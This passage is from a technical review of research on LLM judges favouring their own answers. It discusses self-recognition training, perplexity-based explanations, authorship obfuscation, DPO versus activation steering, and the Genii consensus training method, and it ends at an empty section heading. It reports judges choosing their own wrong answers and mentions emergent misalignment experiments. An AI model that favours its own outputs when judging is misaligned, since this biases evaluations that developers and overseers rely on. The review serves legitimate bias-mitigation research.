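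Another test involved no training and instead labelled each summary with its source. On XSUM, GPT-4 gave its own summaries a preference score of 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones, so its preference followed the label. On CNN/DailyMail, swapping the labels only lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.89, so something other than the label accounted for most of the preference there.

### Newer attempts to train recognition up or down

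In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) repeated the training to increase self-recognition with newer models and tested its effect on a judging task less like the training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on small sets of texts, half of them the model's own. Each model then ranked several models' answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, and the researchers recorded how far its own answers moved up in the ranking.

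After training on pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Training on single answers had smaller effects (0.14 and 0.37 places). Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions, although it chose them more often when asked to pick the better of two. This pattern suggests that some of the effect may be an answering habit that carries over only to similar prompts. But GPT-OSS and Qwen's gains appeared in a ranking task, so a habit of answering "1" or "2" can't easily explain all of the effect.

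St. Amand and colleagues then trained models to identify another model's text as their own. GPT-OSS 20B, trained to claim Qwen's text, ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher, and Qwen, trained to claim text from the larger GPT-OSS 120B, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. The researchers take this as evidence that preference follows claimed authorship and not just better recognition of style. But any training that makes one style the correct answer may lead the judge to rate that style higher, whether or not the prompt calls it "your own". The 2024 length and vowel runs suggest this. Training a model to identify Qwen's text under a neutral name would help distinguish the two explanations.

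Recognition tests may also partly measure preference. St. Amand and colleagues found that models tend to claim to have written whichever text they consider better. When a model compared two texts, its rate of recognising its own text and its rate of preferring it were closely related, with one statistically accounting for 61% to 89% of the variation in the other, depending on the type of task. A judge could therefore like an answer first and then claim it, rather than like it because it recognises it. Preference can't fully explain recognition, however, because most models still recognised their own text slightly better than chance against text from rivals with the same rating on a public leaderboard.

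Models do badly when they have to name a text's author from a longer list. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models attributed 97.7% of texts to the GPT and Claude families, which had written only 40% of them, and their written reasoning often associated those families with high quality. A judge from another family that made this mistake would attribute its own best answers to GPT or Claude.

Training a model to be worse at recognising its own text is much rarer. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, using 2,000 pairs of XSUM summaries with one summary in each pair labelled at random as the model's own, which reduced recognition to chance. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. For Qwen2.5-32B and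 ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, training with random labels made that misalignment worse, whether it came before or after training on the harmful data. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the versions of GPT-4.1 trained on both the random labels and the harmful data.

Their measures cover misalignment, not judging, so they don't show whether self-preference fell. The harm may come from training on random labels in general rather than from the loss of recognition. Still, a developer who wants to stop a judge from recognising its own writing has some reason to check for side effects. No published experiment appears to have lowered recognition while preserving the model's ability to judge, and then measured self-preference.

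### Familiar wording as the cause

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, argue that there is only correlational evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They suggest that a model may instead regard a certain style as good, write in that style, and reward it in others' writing. "Correlational" slightly understates an experiment that changed recognition by training, but their objection holds because the same training could have changed preference in some other way.

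Their own experiments show that beliefs about identity can cause a preference. Without a system prompt telling it which model it was, GPT-4o paired "GPT" with positive words and "Gemini" with negative ones about as often as expected by chance (53%). It favoured GPT in 94% of answers when told it was ChatGPT, and in 0.2% when told it was Gemini. But these tests used the models' names. A judge comparing two unsigned answers would need to recognise the writing before such a belief could matter.

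Wataoka and colleagues' explanation, familiarity, doesn't require recognition. They measure it by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer, $T$ its length in tokens, and $p$ the probability the judge gives to each token. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2, and at 0.1 it would be 10. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity because it chose tokens to which it gave a high probability.

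Wataoka and colleagues took pairs of chatbot answers that humans had already compared and grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. In each group, they compared how often the judge and the humans chose the first answer. Four of the six judges in this analysis favoured the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the more predictable one, more strongly than humans did. The same four treated their own answers much like other models' answers of similar perplexity. If they had favoured their own answers because they recognised them, those answers should have had an extra advantage.

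This is good evidence that predictability influences verdicts, but weaker evidence that it explains self-preference. All six judges were early open models such as Vicuna-13B, and one of them, oasst-pythia-12b, underrated its own answers overall even though they were more predictable to it. GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference in the study, is missing from the analysis because its perplexities were not available. It agreed with the humans in 94.5% of pairs where they had preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of pairs where they had preferred the other. Nobody changed the perplexity of an answer to see whether the verdict would change, so this evidence is correlational too.

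More recent work confirms that models process their own text differently even when they aren't asked who wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that a model's predictions are less spread out after reading its own text than after reading another model's, even when both write as a pirate or a scientist. The effect appears only after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Chen and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, also name post-training data and answer style as factors that affect self-preference and can help reduce it.

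### Disguising the author without retraining

Researchers can also test these explanations by changing the answers instead of the judge. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, used multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each answer was a choice with a short justification. The five main judges ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V3, and the researchers discarded any verdict that changed with the order of the answers.

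In harmful cases, the kind of pair that HSPP covers, the correlation between recognising an answer as one's own and preferring it was 0.63. That is substantial, but it has the problem described above, because judging a wrong answer to be correct could lead a model both to prefer that answer and to identify it as its own.

Mahbub and Feng then had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Recognition fell, and judges chose their own wrong answers less often. The gains for four additional judges were modest:

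| Judge | Correct verdicts in harmful cases, before | After replacing two words |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

Human raters saw no difference in quality between 500 answers with and without the new words, and judges reacted much less to the same edits when neither answer was their own. But two unexpected words also make a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, so the result is consistent with judges favouring either text they recognise as their own or text that is familiar to them.

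Some figures don't fit well with the idea that self-recognition causes self-preference. Mistral Small correctly identified its own answers only 8% of the time, yet it chose its own wrong answer in about 73% of the harmful cases. In a test on code, Llama 3.3 70B judged its own faulty programs against correct ones by GPT-3.5. When another model rewrote the faulty programs in a different style, Llama's share of correct verdicts rose from 23% to 55%, while its recognition rate stayed at about 14%. Judging from the percentages, the test included only about 22 pairs, so this result is only tentative evidence.

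Disguising a judge's own answer also makes the judge less accurate when that answer is the better one. Across all pairs with exactly one correct answer, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, which had shown a particularly strong preference for its own wrong answers.

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. They had expected both to fall, because a little disguise had helped. They conclude that once the style was the same, the judge relied on content and chose the answer it agreed with.

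This result counts against the simplest version of the familiarity explanation, since putting the rival's answer into the judge's own words should have made the judge more likely to choose it. But perplexity depends on content as well as wording, so a claim the judge would rate as wrong may have high perplexity however it is phrased. The paraphrase may also have weakened the rival's argument.

In a final test, Mahbub and Feng separated the effects of style and belief by swapping the justifications. The judge saw the rival's correct choice with a justification the judge had written, and the judge's own wrong choice with a justification the rival had written. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the correct choice, so their own writing could outweigh their original opinion. The two weaker judges became less accurate. Strong models may also write better justifications, which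 would produce the stronger judges' improvement without self-preference.

### What a developer should train against

If recognition causes self-preference, training could aim to reduce the judge's ability to identify its own text, but this is the least promising of the options. Training models to recognise their own text does seem to raise self-preference in some of them, but that doesn't show that reducing recognition would remove the preference that judges already have. The Mistral result also suggests that a judge can favour its own answers while hardly recognising them. The random labels that Tagade and colleagues used are unsuitable for a judge, because training on them rewards it for ignoring the texts.

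If familiarity causes self-preference, training can change how much predictability affects the judge's verdicts, but it can't remove the familiarity directly. A language model's own writing will always be predictable to it, and if training changes how it writes, the new style becomes the familiar one. To weaken the effect on verdicts, the developer would need training pairs in which the more predictable answer is sometimes better and sometimes worse, with answers from many models, including others in the judge's family. This might also reduce family preference, since related models probably write in ways that are easy for the judge to predict.

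The remaining option is to train on the verdict itself, by rewarding the judge for choosing the better answer. The developer doesn't need to know whether recognition, style or shared belief caused an error, but does need reliable labels. The verdict is also the only one of these targets that addresses the result of the paraphrasing test, where the judge preferred its own answer because it believed that answer was correct. Mahbub and Feng argue that no method can remove this part of the bias completely, because a judge has to rely on its beliefs about what is correct. Training can at best make those beliefs more accurate, or make the judge more likely to choose the other answer when it has better support. On present evidence, the verdict is the most sensible target, and familiarity can guide which pairs to include in the training set. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) used DPO, which is training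 of this general kind, as a baseline for activation steering.

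## Direct preference optimisation compared with activation steering

*Breaking the Mirror* (September 2025) seems to be the only published experiment that trained a judge directly on verdicts about its own and another model's answers. The researchers used this DPO training as a baseline, since their main aim was to test whether activation steering worked better. Steering changes the judge's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged.

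### Sorting the judge's verdicts

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 each wrote one-sentence summaries of 1,000 news articles from XSUM, and Llama then judged which summary in each pair was better. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and discarded pairs in which the order changed the verdict.

To decide which summary really was better, they used three gold judges from other model families: Microsoft's Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The majority vote counted as the truth. Comparing it with Llama's verdict gives three groups:

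- **Illegitimate self-preference:** Llama chose its own summary, but the gold judges preferred GPT-3.5's. This is harmful self-preference, with gold judges instead of an answer key.
- **Legitimate self-preference:** Llama and the gold judges both chose Llama's summary.
- **Unbiased agreement:** Llama and the gold judges both chose GPT-3.5's summary.

In one illegitimate case, Llama preferred its own summary of an article about the delayed Edinburgh tram project to GPT-3.5's. Llama's summary dated the project to 2003, a year that the article as printed in the paper doesn't mention. GPT-3.5's summary had no such date and covered the opening of the line as well as the inquiry into it.

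The researchers left out a fourth possibility, that Llama chooses GPT-3.5's summary when its own is better. This was probably not rare. With authorship hidden, Llama gave its own summaries an average probability of 0.52, while the gold judges preferred them in 48% of pairs. If we treat the average probability as a share of votes, Llama wrongly chose its own summary only about 4 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected it. So if it wrongly chose its own summary in much more than 4% of pairs, it must often have wrongly rejected it too, and the study doesn't show whether either method corrected those rejections.

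When labels in the prompt identified Llama's own summary, the average rose to 0.72. However, that prompt also included the instruction to "consider your own writing preferences", so the labels may not explain the whole increase.

The gold labels are least reliable in the illegitimate group, which matters most because it contains the cases the study counts as Llama's bias. People checked 283 of the gold judges' decisions and agreed with 90.5% of them in the unbiased-agreement group, 84.7% in the legitimate group and only 43.8% in the illegitimate group. If the checkers had to pick one of the two summaries, they sided with Llama in most of the illegitimate cases they checked.

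Given the same figures, overall agreement could be 80.2% only if between 11% and 22% of the checked cases, or about 31 to 62 pairs, were illegitimate self-preference.

### The DPO baseline

The researchers trained Llama with DPO to predict the gold judges' verdicts, using the prompt that hides authorship. In each training pair, the preferred output was the number of the summary that the gold judges chose, and the dispreferred output was the other number. They used examples from all three groups, so the training also rewarded Llama for choosing its own summary when the gold judges agreed with that choice.

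They did not retrain all 8 billion weights. They used a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices, $r$ is their inner dimension (the rank), and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Both $r$ and $\alpha$ were 64. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the adapter has about 524,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training ran for three passes over the data, with eight pairs per update, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and a DPO parameter $\beta$ of 0.1.

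The researchers don't say how many pairs they trained on or whether they set any aside for testing. They do say that their human check covered every annotated decision, 283 in all. If those were also the training pairs, training took only about 106 updates.

After DPO training, Llama changed its verdict in 49% of the illegitimate cases, correcting those errors. It also changed 8% of its verdicts in the unbiased-agreement group and 11% in the legitimate group. Those verdicts had been correct by the gold judges' standard, so each change was a new error.

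### How to build and apply a steering vector

If a judge's activations differ consistently between biased and unbiased verdicts, adding that difference to its activations might change its verdict from one kind to the other.

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) does this by averaging. The researchers collected the activations at a given layer for a set of unbiased verdicts, $X_+$, and a set of biased ones, $X_-$, and subtracted one average from the other:

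$$v = \frac{1}{|X_+|}\sum_{X_+} h(p,c) \;-\; \frac{1}{|X_-|}\sum_{X_-} h(p,c)$$

Here $h(p,c)$ is the list of activations after the model has read prompt $p$ and verdict $c$. When the judge runs, the software adds a multiple of $v$ to its activations at that layer. If the first activation averages 0.8 for unbiased verdicts and 0.2 for biased ones, the first entry of $v$ is 0.6, and a multiplier of 0.1 adds 0.06 to that activation in every comparison.

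The researchers also learned a vector by optimisation. They froze the model and adjusted the vector at layer 14 over 20 rounds to make the gold judges' choice more likely and Llama's original choice less likely. They used the 20% of illegitimate cases in which Llama had been most confident in its own summary. This took far fewer examples than averaging.

An earlier blog post, *Manipulating Self-Preference in LLMs*, describes a similar experiment with the same judge and rival but longer summaries. The researchers recorded activations in all 32 layers at the last ten token positions, which gave 320 possible vectors, and averaged each vector over 155 contrasting pairs. They also removed the part of each vector that only reflected whether the model was about to write, for example, "A" or "B". Adding the best vector switched about 85% of verdicts for GPT-3.5 to Llama's own summary. Subtracting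 it switched only about 26% of Llama's self-preferring verdicts to GPT-3.5.

In that experiment, the vectors from layers 14 to 16 could increase self-preference but hardly reduce it. Those layers worked best in *Breaking the Mirror*, so the result seems to depend heavily on how researchers build the vector.

### What each method changed

Three of the four steering vectors in *Breaking the Mirror* flipped 97% of the illegitimate cases, about twice as many as DPO. The table shows the share of verdicts that each method changed. A perfect correction would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the other two.

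| Correction | Illegitimate self-preference | Unbiased agreement | Legitimate self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about bias in the prompt | 0% | 88% | 100% |
| DPO | 49% | 8% | 11% |
| Optimised vector, authorship shown | 23% | 83% | 78% |
| CAA vector, authorship shown | 97% | 20% | 93% |
| Optimised vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 50% | 47% |
| CAA vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 23% | 87% |

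The row for the prompt warning is hard to believe. According to it, the judge kept all of its wrong verdicts and reversed nearly all of its correct ones, which it could hardly do without knowing the gold judges' verdicts. The last two figures in that row may instead be the shares of verdicts that stayed the same, in which case the warning had almost no effect. The row for the optimised vector with authorship shown has the same odd pattern.

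The DPO row makes more sense as it stands. If its figures were also shares of verdicts that stayed the same, training on the gold labels would have reversed about 90% of the verdicts that already matched those labels. The researchers' discussion confirms that the CAA rows show flips. The possible mix-up is still a reason not to rely too heavily on any single number in the table.

The steering vectors overturned many correct verdicts. With the CAA vector and hidden authorship, Llama chose its own summary in only 13% of the cases where both it and the gold judges had originally preferred that summary. The optimised vector preserved more of these verdicts, but it reversed about half of the correct verdicts in both groups.

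If the three groups are weighted equally, the untreated judge matches the gold labels in 67% of cases. DPO raises this to 77%. The optimised vector with hidden authorship leaves it at 67%, and the two CAA vectors lower it to about 62%. Steering probably did worse in practice, because illegitimate cases were the smallest part of the human-checked set. If the evaluation had the same mix, the untreated judge was right in 78% to 89% of cases, and the judge with the optimised vector was right in about 60%.

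An average can hide this damage. When authorship was hidden, the optimised vector lowered Llama's average probability of preferring its own summaries to 0.50, which is close to the gold judges' 48% but is also what a judge that chose at random would average.

One of the NeurIPS 2025 abstracts for *Breaking the Mirror* is more cautious than the preprint. It describes steering mainly as a way to study self-preference and names the instability on legitimate cases as a key limitation.

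### A judge that always rejects its own answers

In an invented example, a judge compares six pairs of summaries, two from each group. The researchers then replace it with a judge that always chooses the other model's summary, whatever the summaries contain.

| Pair | Better summary | Original verdict | New verdict | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rival's | Own | Rival's | Corrects an error |
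| 2 | Rival's | Own | Rival's | Corrects an error |
| 3 | Rival's | Rival's | Rival's | None |
| 4 | Rival's | Rival's | Rival's | None |
| 5 | Own | Own | Rival's | Creates an error |
| 6 | Own | Own | Rival's | Creates an error |

The new judge always chooses the rival's answer. That is right on the first two pairs, which are the illegitimate cases, and on the next two, so its errors appear only in the legitimate cases, where its own answer is better. Both judges get four of the six pairs right, but the new judge is biased against its own answers rather than toward them.

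This is overcorrection, and the CAA vectors come close to it. The always-rejecting judge would score 100%, 0% and 100% in the three columns of the previous table, and the CAA vector with hidden authorship scored 97%, 23% and 87%.

A fixed vector is particularly prone to overcorrection because it pushes every comparison in the same direction. As a rough model, we can reuse the earlier formula, with $\delta$ now standing for the difference in quality as the judge perceives it, and let steering subtract a constant $c$:

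$$P(\text{judge picks its own answer}) = \sigma(\delta + b - c)$$

If the judge has a constant bias of $b = 0.5$, setting $c$ to 0.5 removes it exactly. But this won't flip every illegitimate verdict, because some are also due to the judge misjudging quality. When the judge is 95% sure that its own inferior summary is better, $\delta + b$ is about 3, and only a larger $c$ will reverse the verdict. The same $c$ will also reverse every legitimate verdict that the judge was less than 95% sure of.

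A flip rate near 100% in the first group is therefore not the right target for a constant correction. With authorship hidden, Llama's average preference for its own summaries was only about 4 points above the gold judges', so removing the difference would have meant changing a small share of its verdicts. To correct all the errors in its own favour, Llama would have to judge summaries better, which a constant correction cannot make it do.

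### Whether the DPO baseline was a fair test of training

DPO's lower score on the illegitimate cases is weak evidence about training in general, because the run was probably too short and the human checkers disagreed with more than half of the gold labels in that group. Judged on all three groups together, DPO was the best correction in the study.

Llama was probably undertrained. The researchers write that they trained on all the examples in the three groups, so they probably tested on the same pairs. An adapter of this size should be able to memorise a few hundred one-character answers, yet Llama still gave the wrong answer in half of the illegitimate cases. With the mix of cases that the human check suggests, DPO changed overall agreement with the gold labels by between −4 and +5 points.

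Because the DPO loss starts at the same value for every pair, a confident mistake initially gets no more weight than a verdict that was already right. Suppose Llama gives its own summary a probability of 0.9 and the better one 0.1. When training has made the two equally likely, the loss for that pair has only fallen from 0.69 to 0.59, so further updates would still strongly favour the better summary. With a low learning rate and perhaps a hundred updates, many confident mistakes may not have moved far enough to be corrected.

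The composition of the data can't have helped either, since most of the examples were probably cases that Llama already judged correctly. Such cases are needed to prevent overcorrection, but the researchers could have given the illegitimate cases more weight or labelled more of XSUM's 200,000-plus articles. They report one run with one set of training parameters, and did not compare DPO with SFT on the same labels, an obvious alternative for a one-character output.

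The human check makes even the ranking of the methods uncertain. A judge that matched the human checkers would have changed about 44% of the verdicts in the illegitimate group. Steering changed 97% and DPO changed 49%, so steering may be further from human judgment despite its higher flip rate. Nobody reported whether DPO changed the same verdicts that the checkers would have, so the similar percentages aren't evidence that DPO's changes were right.

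These results don't establish that the DPO baseline succeeded. If the training and test pairs were the same, some of the gain could be memorisation. The study covered one judge, one rival and one kind of text. The researchers also looked at programming problems from the APPS dataset, where Llama again overrated its own answers, but they reported no DPO or steering results for those problems.

A later paper by mostly the same people, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raises a further doubt about what the training corrected. Its control with stand-in answers also covered Llama 3.1 8B. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5%, 7.6 points lower than for the other models' wrong answers. On everyday instructions from AlpacaEval, the average was 39.1%, of which 6.8 points were specific to its own answers. *Breaking the Mirror* has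 no such control, so many of its illegitimate cases could be ordinary mistakes about which summary was better. DPO may have corrected some of those mistakes without reducing Llama's preference for its own writing.

### Later attempts

No later trial seems to have used SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning to train a judge on verdicts comparing its own answers with others' and then measured self-preference. Some researchers have used DPO to train several judges toward their group's consensus, which is a less direct approach.

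*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in method. (This is not the Yang group that measured self-preference with pairs of equal quality.) The researchers trained judges with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, built from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, using SFT, DPO and GRPO in turn. SFT taught the judge to follow explicit criteria. For DPO, the preferred verdict came from a stronger teacher model and the dispreferred one from the judge in training or a weaker model. The training data varied features that should not affect a verdict, including the order, length and format of the answers and which teacher model the material came from. GRPO rewarded the judge for giving consistent results whether it scored answers separately or compared them.

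The 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with human labels in 76.8% of test cases, up from 69.6% before training. Without the DPO stage, which was meant to reduce bias, it reached 75.7%, so that stage added only about one percentage point. The paper lists the origin of an answer among the biases that affect judges, but it reports results for accuracy, consistency and speed, not for self-preference. A judge trained this way could have become more accurate and still favour its own answers as much as before.

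In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues did measure self-preference after training, but they trained models to write answers rather than to judge them. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. The resulting Llama had a DBG score of 2.1%, compared with 10.5% for Meta's Instruct version, and the resulting Qwen had 1.1%, compared with 2.1% for the Qwen Instruct version. The paper also gives scores of 6.1% and 7.6% for these two Instruct versions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

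Chen and colleagues suggest that shared data makes the models write and judge more alike. If so, part of the improvement may come from the similarity of the answers. A judge has little reason to prefer its own answer to one written in nearly the same style, but the preference could return if the other model writes in a different style. The experiment also compares separately trained models, not the same judge before and after a correction.

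Other recent work leaves the judge's weights unchanged. Yang and colleagues, who developed the equal-quality test, had judges compare answers on separate criteria instead of overall, and report that this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five strong reward models favoured the styles of particular models. They also tried to correct several biases inside reward models with a linear intervention, as activation steering does, and found that it worked for only some of them.

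## Training several judges toward their group's consensus

Group-Based Polling Optimization, or Genii, trains several models together so that each one moves toward the answers the group agrees on. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026; preprint October 2025) introduced it in *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* to stop judges from favouring their own answers. The method needs no human labels or stronger teacher model.

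The DPO baseline in *Breaking the Mirror* trained a judge on verdicts. Genii instead trains the models to answer questions, and the researchers then test them as judges.

### How Genii builds a training pair

The main group consisted of Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each query, the procedure has five steps:

1. One model, the client, writes an answer.
2. The other two models, the servers, answer the same query.
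3. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The client's answer gets a consensus score, which is its average similarity to the servers' answers.
4. The client repeats this until it has five scored answers, and then the next model becomes the client. This gives 15 scored answers per query.
5. The answer with the highest score and the answer with the lowest form a DPO pair, and all three models train on that pair.

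For the $k$-th answer of model $i$, the consensus score is

$$S(i,k) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos\Big(\text{Emb}\big(y_k^{(i)}\big),\,\text{Emb}\big(V_j(q)\big)\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of models, $y_k^{(i)}$ the client's answer, $V_j(q)$ server $j$'s answer to query $q$, and Emb the embedding model. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lower otherwise. The formula doesn't use any server's opinion of the client's answer, although Liu and colleagues describe the servers as evaluating the client by their own criteria.

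In an invented example, models A, B and C each answer once when asked for the capital of Australia:

| Answer | Similarity to the other two | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Canberra." | 0.90 (B), 0.80 (C) | 0.85 |
| B: "Canberra, a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne." | 0.90 (A), 0.76 (C) | 0.83 |
| C: "Sydney." | 0.80 (A), 0.76 (B) | 0.78 |

Training uses A's answer as the preferred output and C's as the dispreferred one, which reinforces A's own answer and penalises C's. B wrote neither, but it also learns to answer more like A and less like C.

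This calculation does not depend on Canberra being correct. If A and B had said Sydney and C had said Canberra, with the same similarities, all three models would have learned to say Sydney.

Similarity between embeddings can also reflect length and format, so the score is only a rough measure of agreement about facts. Liu and colleagues checked it on 200 instructions with six candidate answers each. The highest-scoring answer matched the human annotators' choice more than 60% of the time, much more often than a random pick. Another LLM, GLM-4.5, seems to have judged the matches, requiring only that two answers have the same main meaning. The check did not cover the lowest-scoring answers, which make up half of every training pair.

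The training set had 7,992 queries. Two thirds were general instructions, and the rest came from five question-answering datasets. As in *Breaking the Mirror*, the researchers trained low-rank adapters.

Training on answers can affect verdicts because the same weights produce both. It can also affect them more directly in the accuracy tests, where the judge is instructed to write its own answer before comparing the two candidates. A model that answers better then has a better answer to compare them with. The prompt for measuring self-preference does not include this instruction.

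### Results by model

Liu and colleagues measured judges' accuracy on five judging benchmarks. On three sets of factual questions, they also measured HSPP, the share of pairs in which a judge picks its own wrong answer over a rival's right one. In the mixed-family group, HSPP fell most for Qwen2.5-7B on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, from 70.13% to 49.19%. Supervised fine-tuning on verdicts from the larger Qwen3-32B lowered it to 51.88%, so Genii did only slightly better than that method here.

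The researchers also trained a group of three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The table gives plain averages of their results.

| Group | Judge | HSPP before | HSPP after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7% | 2.6% | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| Mixed | Gemma 2 9B | 39.8% | 34.7% | 60.5% | 64.2% |
| Mixed | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.5% | 50.6% | 63.6% | 66.7% |
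| Qwen only | Qwen2.5-3B | 35.9% | 18.6% | 53.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen only | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.5% | 35.0% | 63.6% | 64.2% |
| Qwen only | Qwen2.5-14B | 38.3% | 36.1% | 68.9% | 70.8% |

Some individual results worsened, which is not visible in the averages. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B's HSPP rose from 21.40% to 31.13%. Llama's accuracy fell from 47.20% to 45.95% on UltraFeedback and from 71.07% to 66.17% on PreferenceBench. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models each lost about four points on PreferenceBench when they trained with other Qwen models. Five of 24 comparisons in the Qwen group contradict Liu and colleagues' statement that every model in the group improved on every dataset.

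They also claim that Genii outperforms supervised training on judgments. This is true of average accuracy for Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B, but not for Llama. Supervised training raised Llama's average accuracy from 49.7% to 60.9%, while Genii left it unchanged.

There are two reasons to be cautious about Llama's low HSPP. The reported percentages fit a TriviaQA test with just 76 relevant pairs. If that was the number, the fall from 3.95% to 1.32% was a change from three wrong choices to one. A judge can also get a low HSPP because its verdicts change with the order of the answers. In a separate test on RewardBench, the untrained Llama was right 74% of the time when the better answer came first and 30% when it came second. If Liu and colleagues counted conflicting verdicts as ties, as Chen and colleagues did when they introduced the measure, such a judge would rarely be recorded as choosing its own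 answer.

Genii reduced Llama's sensitivity to order. On the same benchmark, the trained model scored 58% and 57% in the two positions. But Gemma's gap between positions on RewardBench grew from about 2 points to 8.

Qwen2.5-7B's HSPP fell about twice as far in a group of its siblings as in a mixed group. This is surprising, because if Genii works because judges with different tastes correct one another, siblings should help less. The untrained figures are identical in both experiments, which suggests that the researchers used the same test pairs. The stronger 14-billion-parameter sibling may have supplied better answers, which would make the larger drop an effect of quality rather than diversity.

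### Removing parts of the method

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a method to see how much it contributes. These are averages over the same tests:

| Training | Gemma HSPP | Gemma accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B HSPP | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 60.5% | 65.5% | 63.6% |
| Genii | 34.7% | 64.2% | 50.6% | 66.7% |
| DPO on randomly chosen pairs | 45.7% | 58.9% | 54.0% | 63.5% |
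| SFT on the preferred answers only | 56.7% | 58.8% | 54.2% | 58.1% |
| Genii with Llama as the only partner | 40.8% | 63.5% | 52.5% | 66.3% |
| Genii without partners | 43.5% | 55.7% | 54.0% | 61.2% |

Most of the fall in Qwen's HSPP had little to do with consensus. When the researchers chose the preferred and dispreferred answers at random instead of by consensus score, HSPP still fell by 11.5 points, compared with 14.9 for the full method. Accuracy stayed the same, so the random pairs had not made Qwen a better judge. Training Qwen without partners also lowered its HSPP by 11.5 points, but reduced its accuracy.

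Gemma's results are better evidence that the consensus scores help. Training on random pairs raised its HSPP by about 6 points, while Genii, which chooses pairs by consensus, lowered it by about 5, a difference of about 11 points. Fine-tuning Gemma only on the answers the group preferred raised HSPP by 17 points, so lowering it apparently also required examples of answers to avoid.

### Weaker models as partners

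Liu and colleagues say that weaker models can improve stronger ones, and cite the drop in performance when they removed Llama. They never removed Llama alone, but their other runs allow a similar comparison. Adding Llama as a partner raised average accuracy by 7.7 points for Gemma and 5.1 points for Qwen, compared with training each by itself. It lowered HSPP by 2.6 and 1.5 points, respectively.

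But Llama, though a weak judge, was probably the best of the three at answering TriviaQA questions. Going by the percentages, Llama was wrong and a rival right in 76 pairs, compared with 295 for Gemma and 559 for Qwen. Genii trains on answers, so the training data included Llama's better answers but not its poor verdicts.

Qwen2.5-14B's improvement in accuracy supports the claim better, because both of its partners were smaller models from the same family. But it was never trained alone or on random pairs, so we don't know how much the partners contributed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that the similarity between a weak supervisor and a strong student can predict how much the student gains, which suggests that results from one group of partners may not hold for another.

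### Cost

The cost comparison covers Qwen2.5-7B and counts total hours of graphics processor (GPU) time.

| Method | GPU hours | Average HSPP |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 1.3 | 65.5% |
| Majority vote over ten verdicts by the same judge | 15.0 | 69.1% |
| SFT on verdicts | 7.7 | 54.6% |
| Genii, 3 answers per model | 10.7 | 52.6% |
| Genii, 5 answers per model | 13.3 | 50.6% |
| Genii, 7 answers per model | 15.9 | 52.1% |
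| Genii, 9 answers per model | 18.5 | 51.5% |

Genii requires extra computation before deployment. Once trained, the judge needs one call per comparison, whereas voting over ten verdicts needs ten. The voting also made Qwen's HSPP slightly worse, presumably because repeated verdicts from one judge share the same bias.

Having each model write more than five answers did not help. HSPP varied by up to two points between these four settings without a clear trend, so differences of that size elsewhere in the study may be noise. Genii's 3.4-point advantage over random pairs for Qwen is not much larger.

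### Whether the trained judge was tested on its own answers

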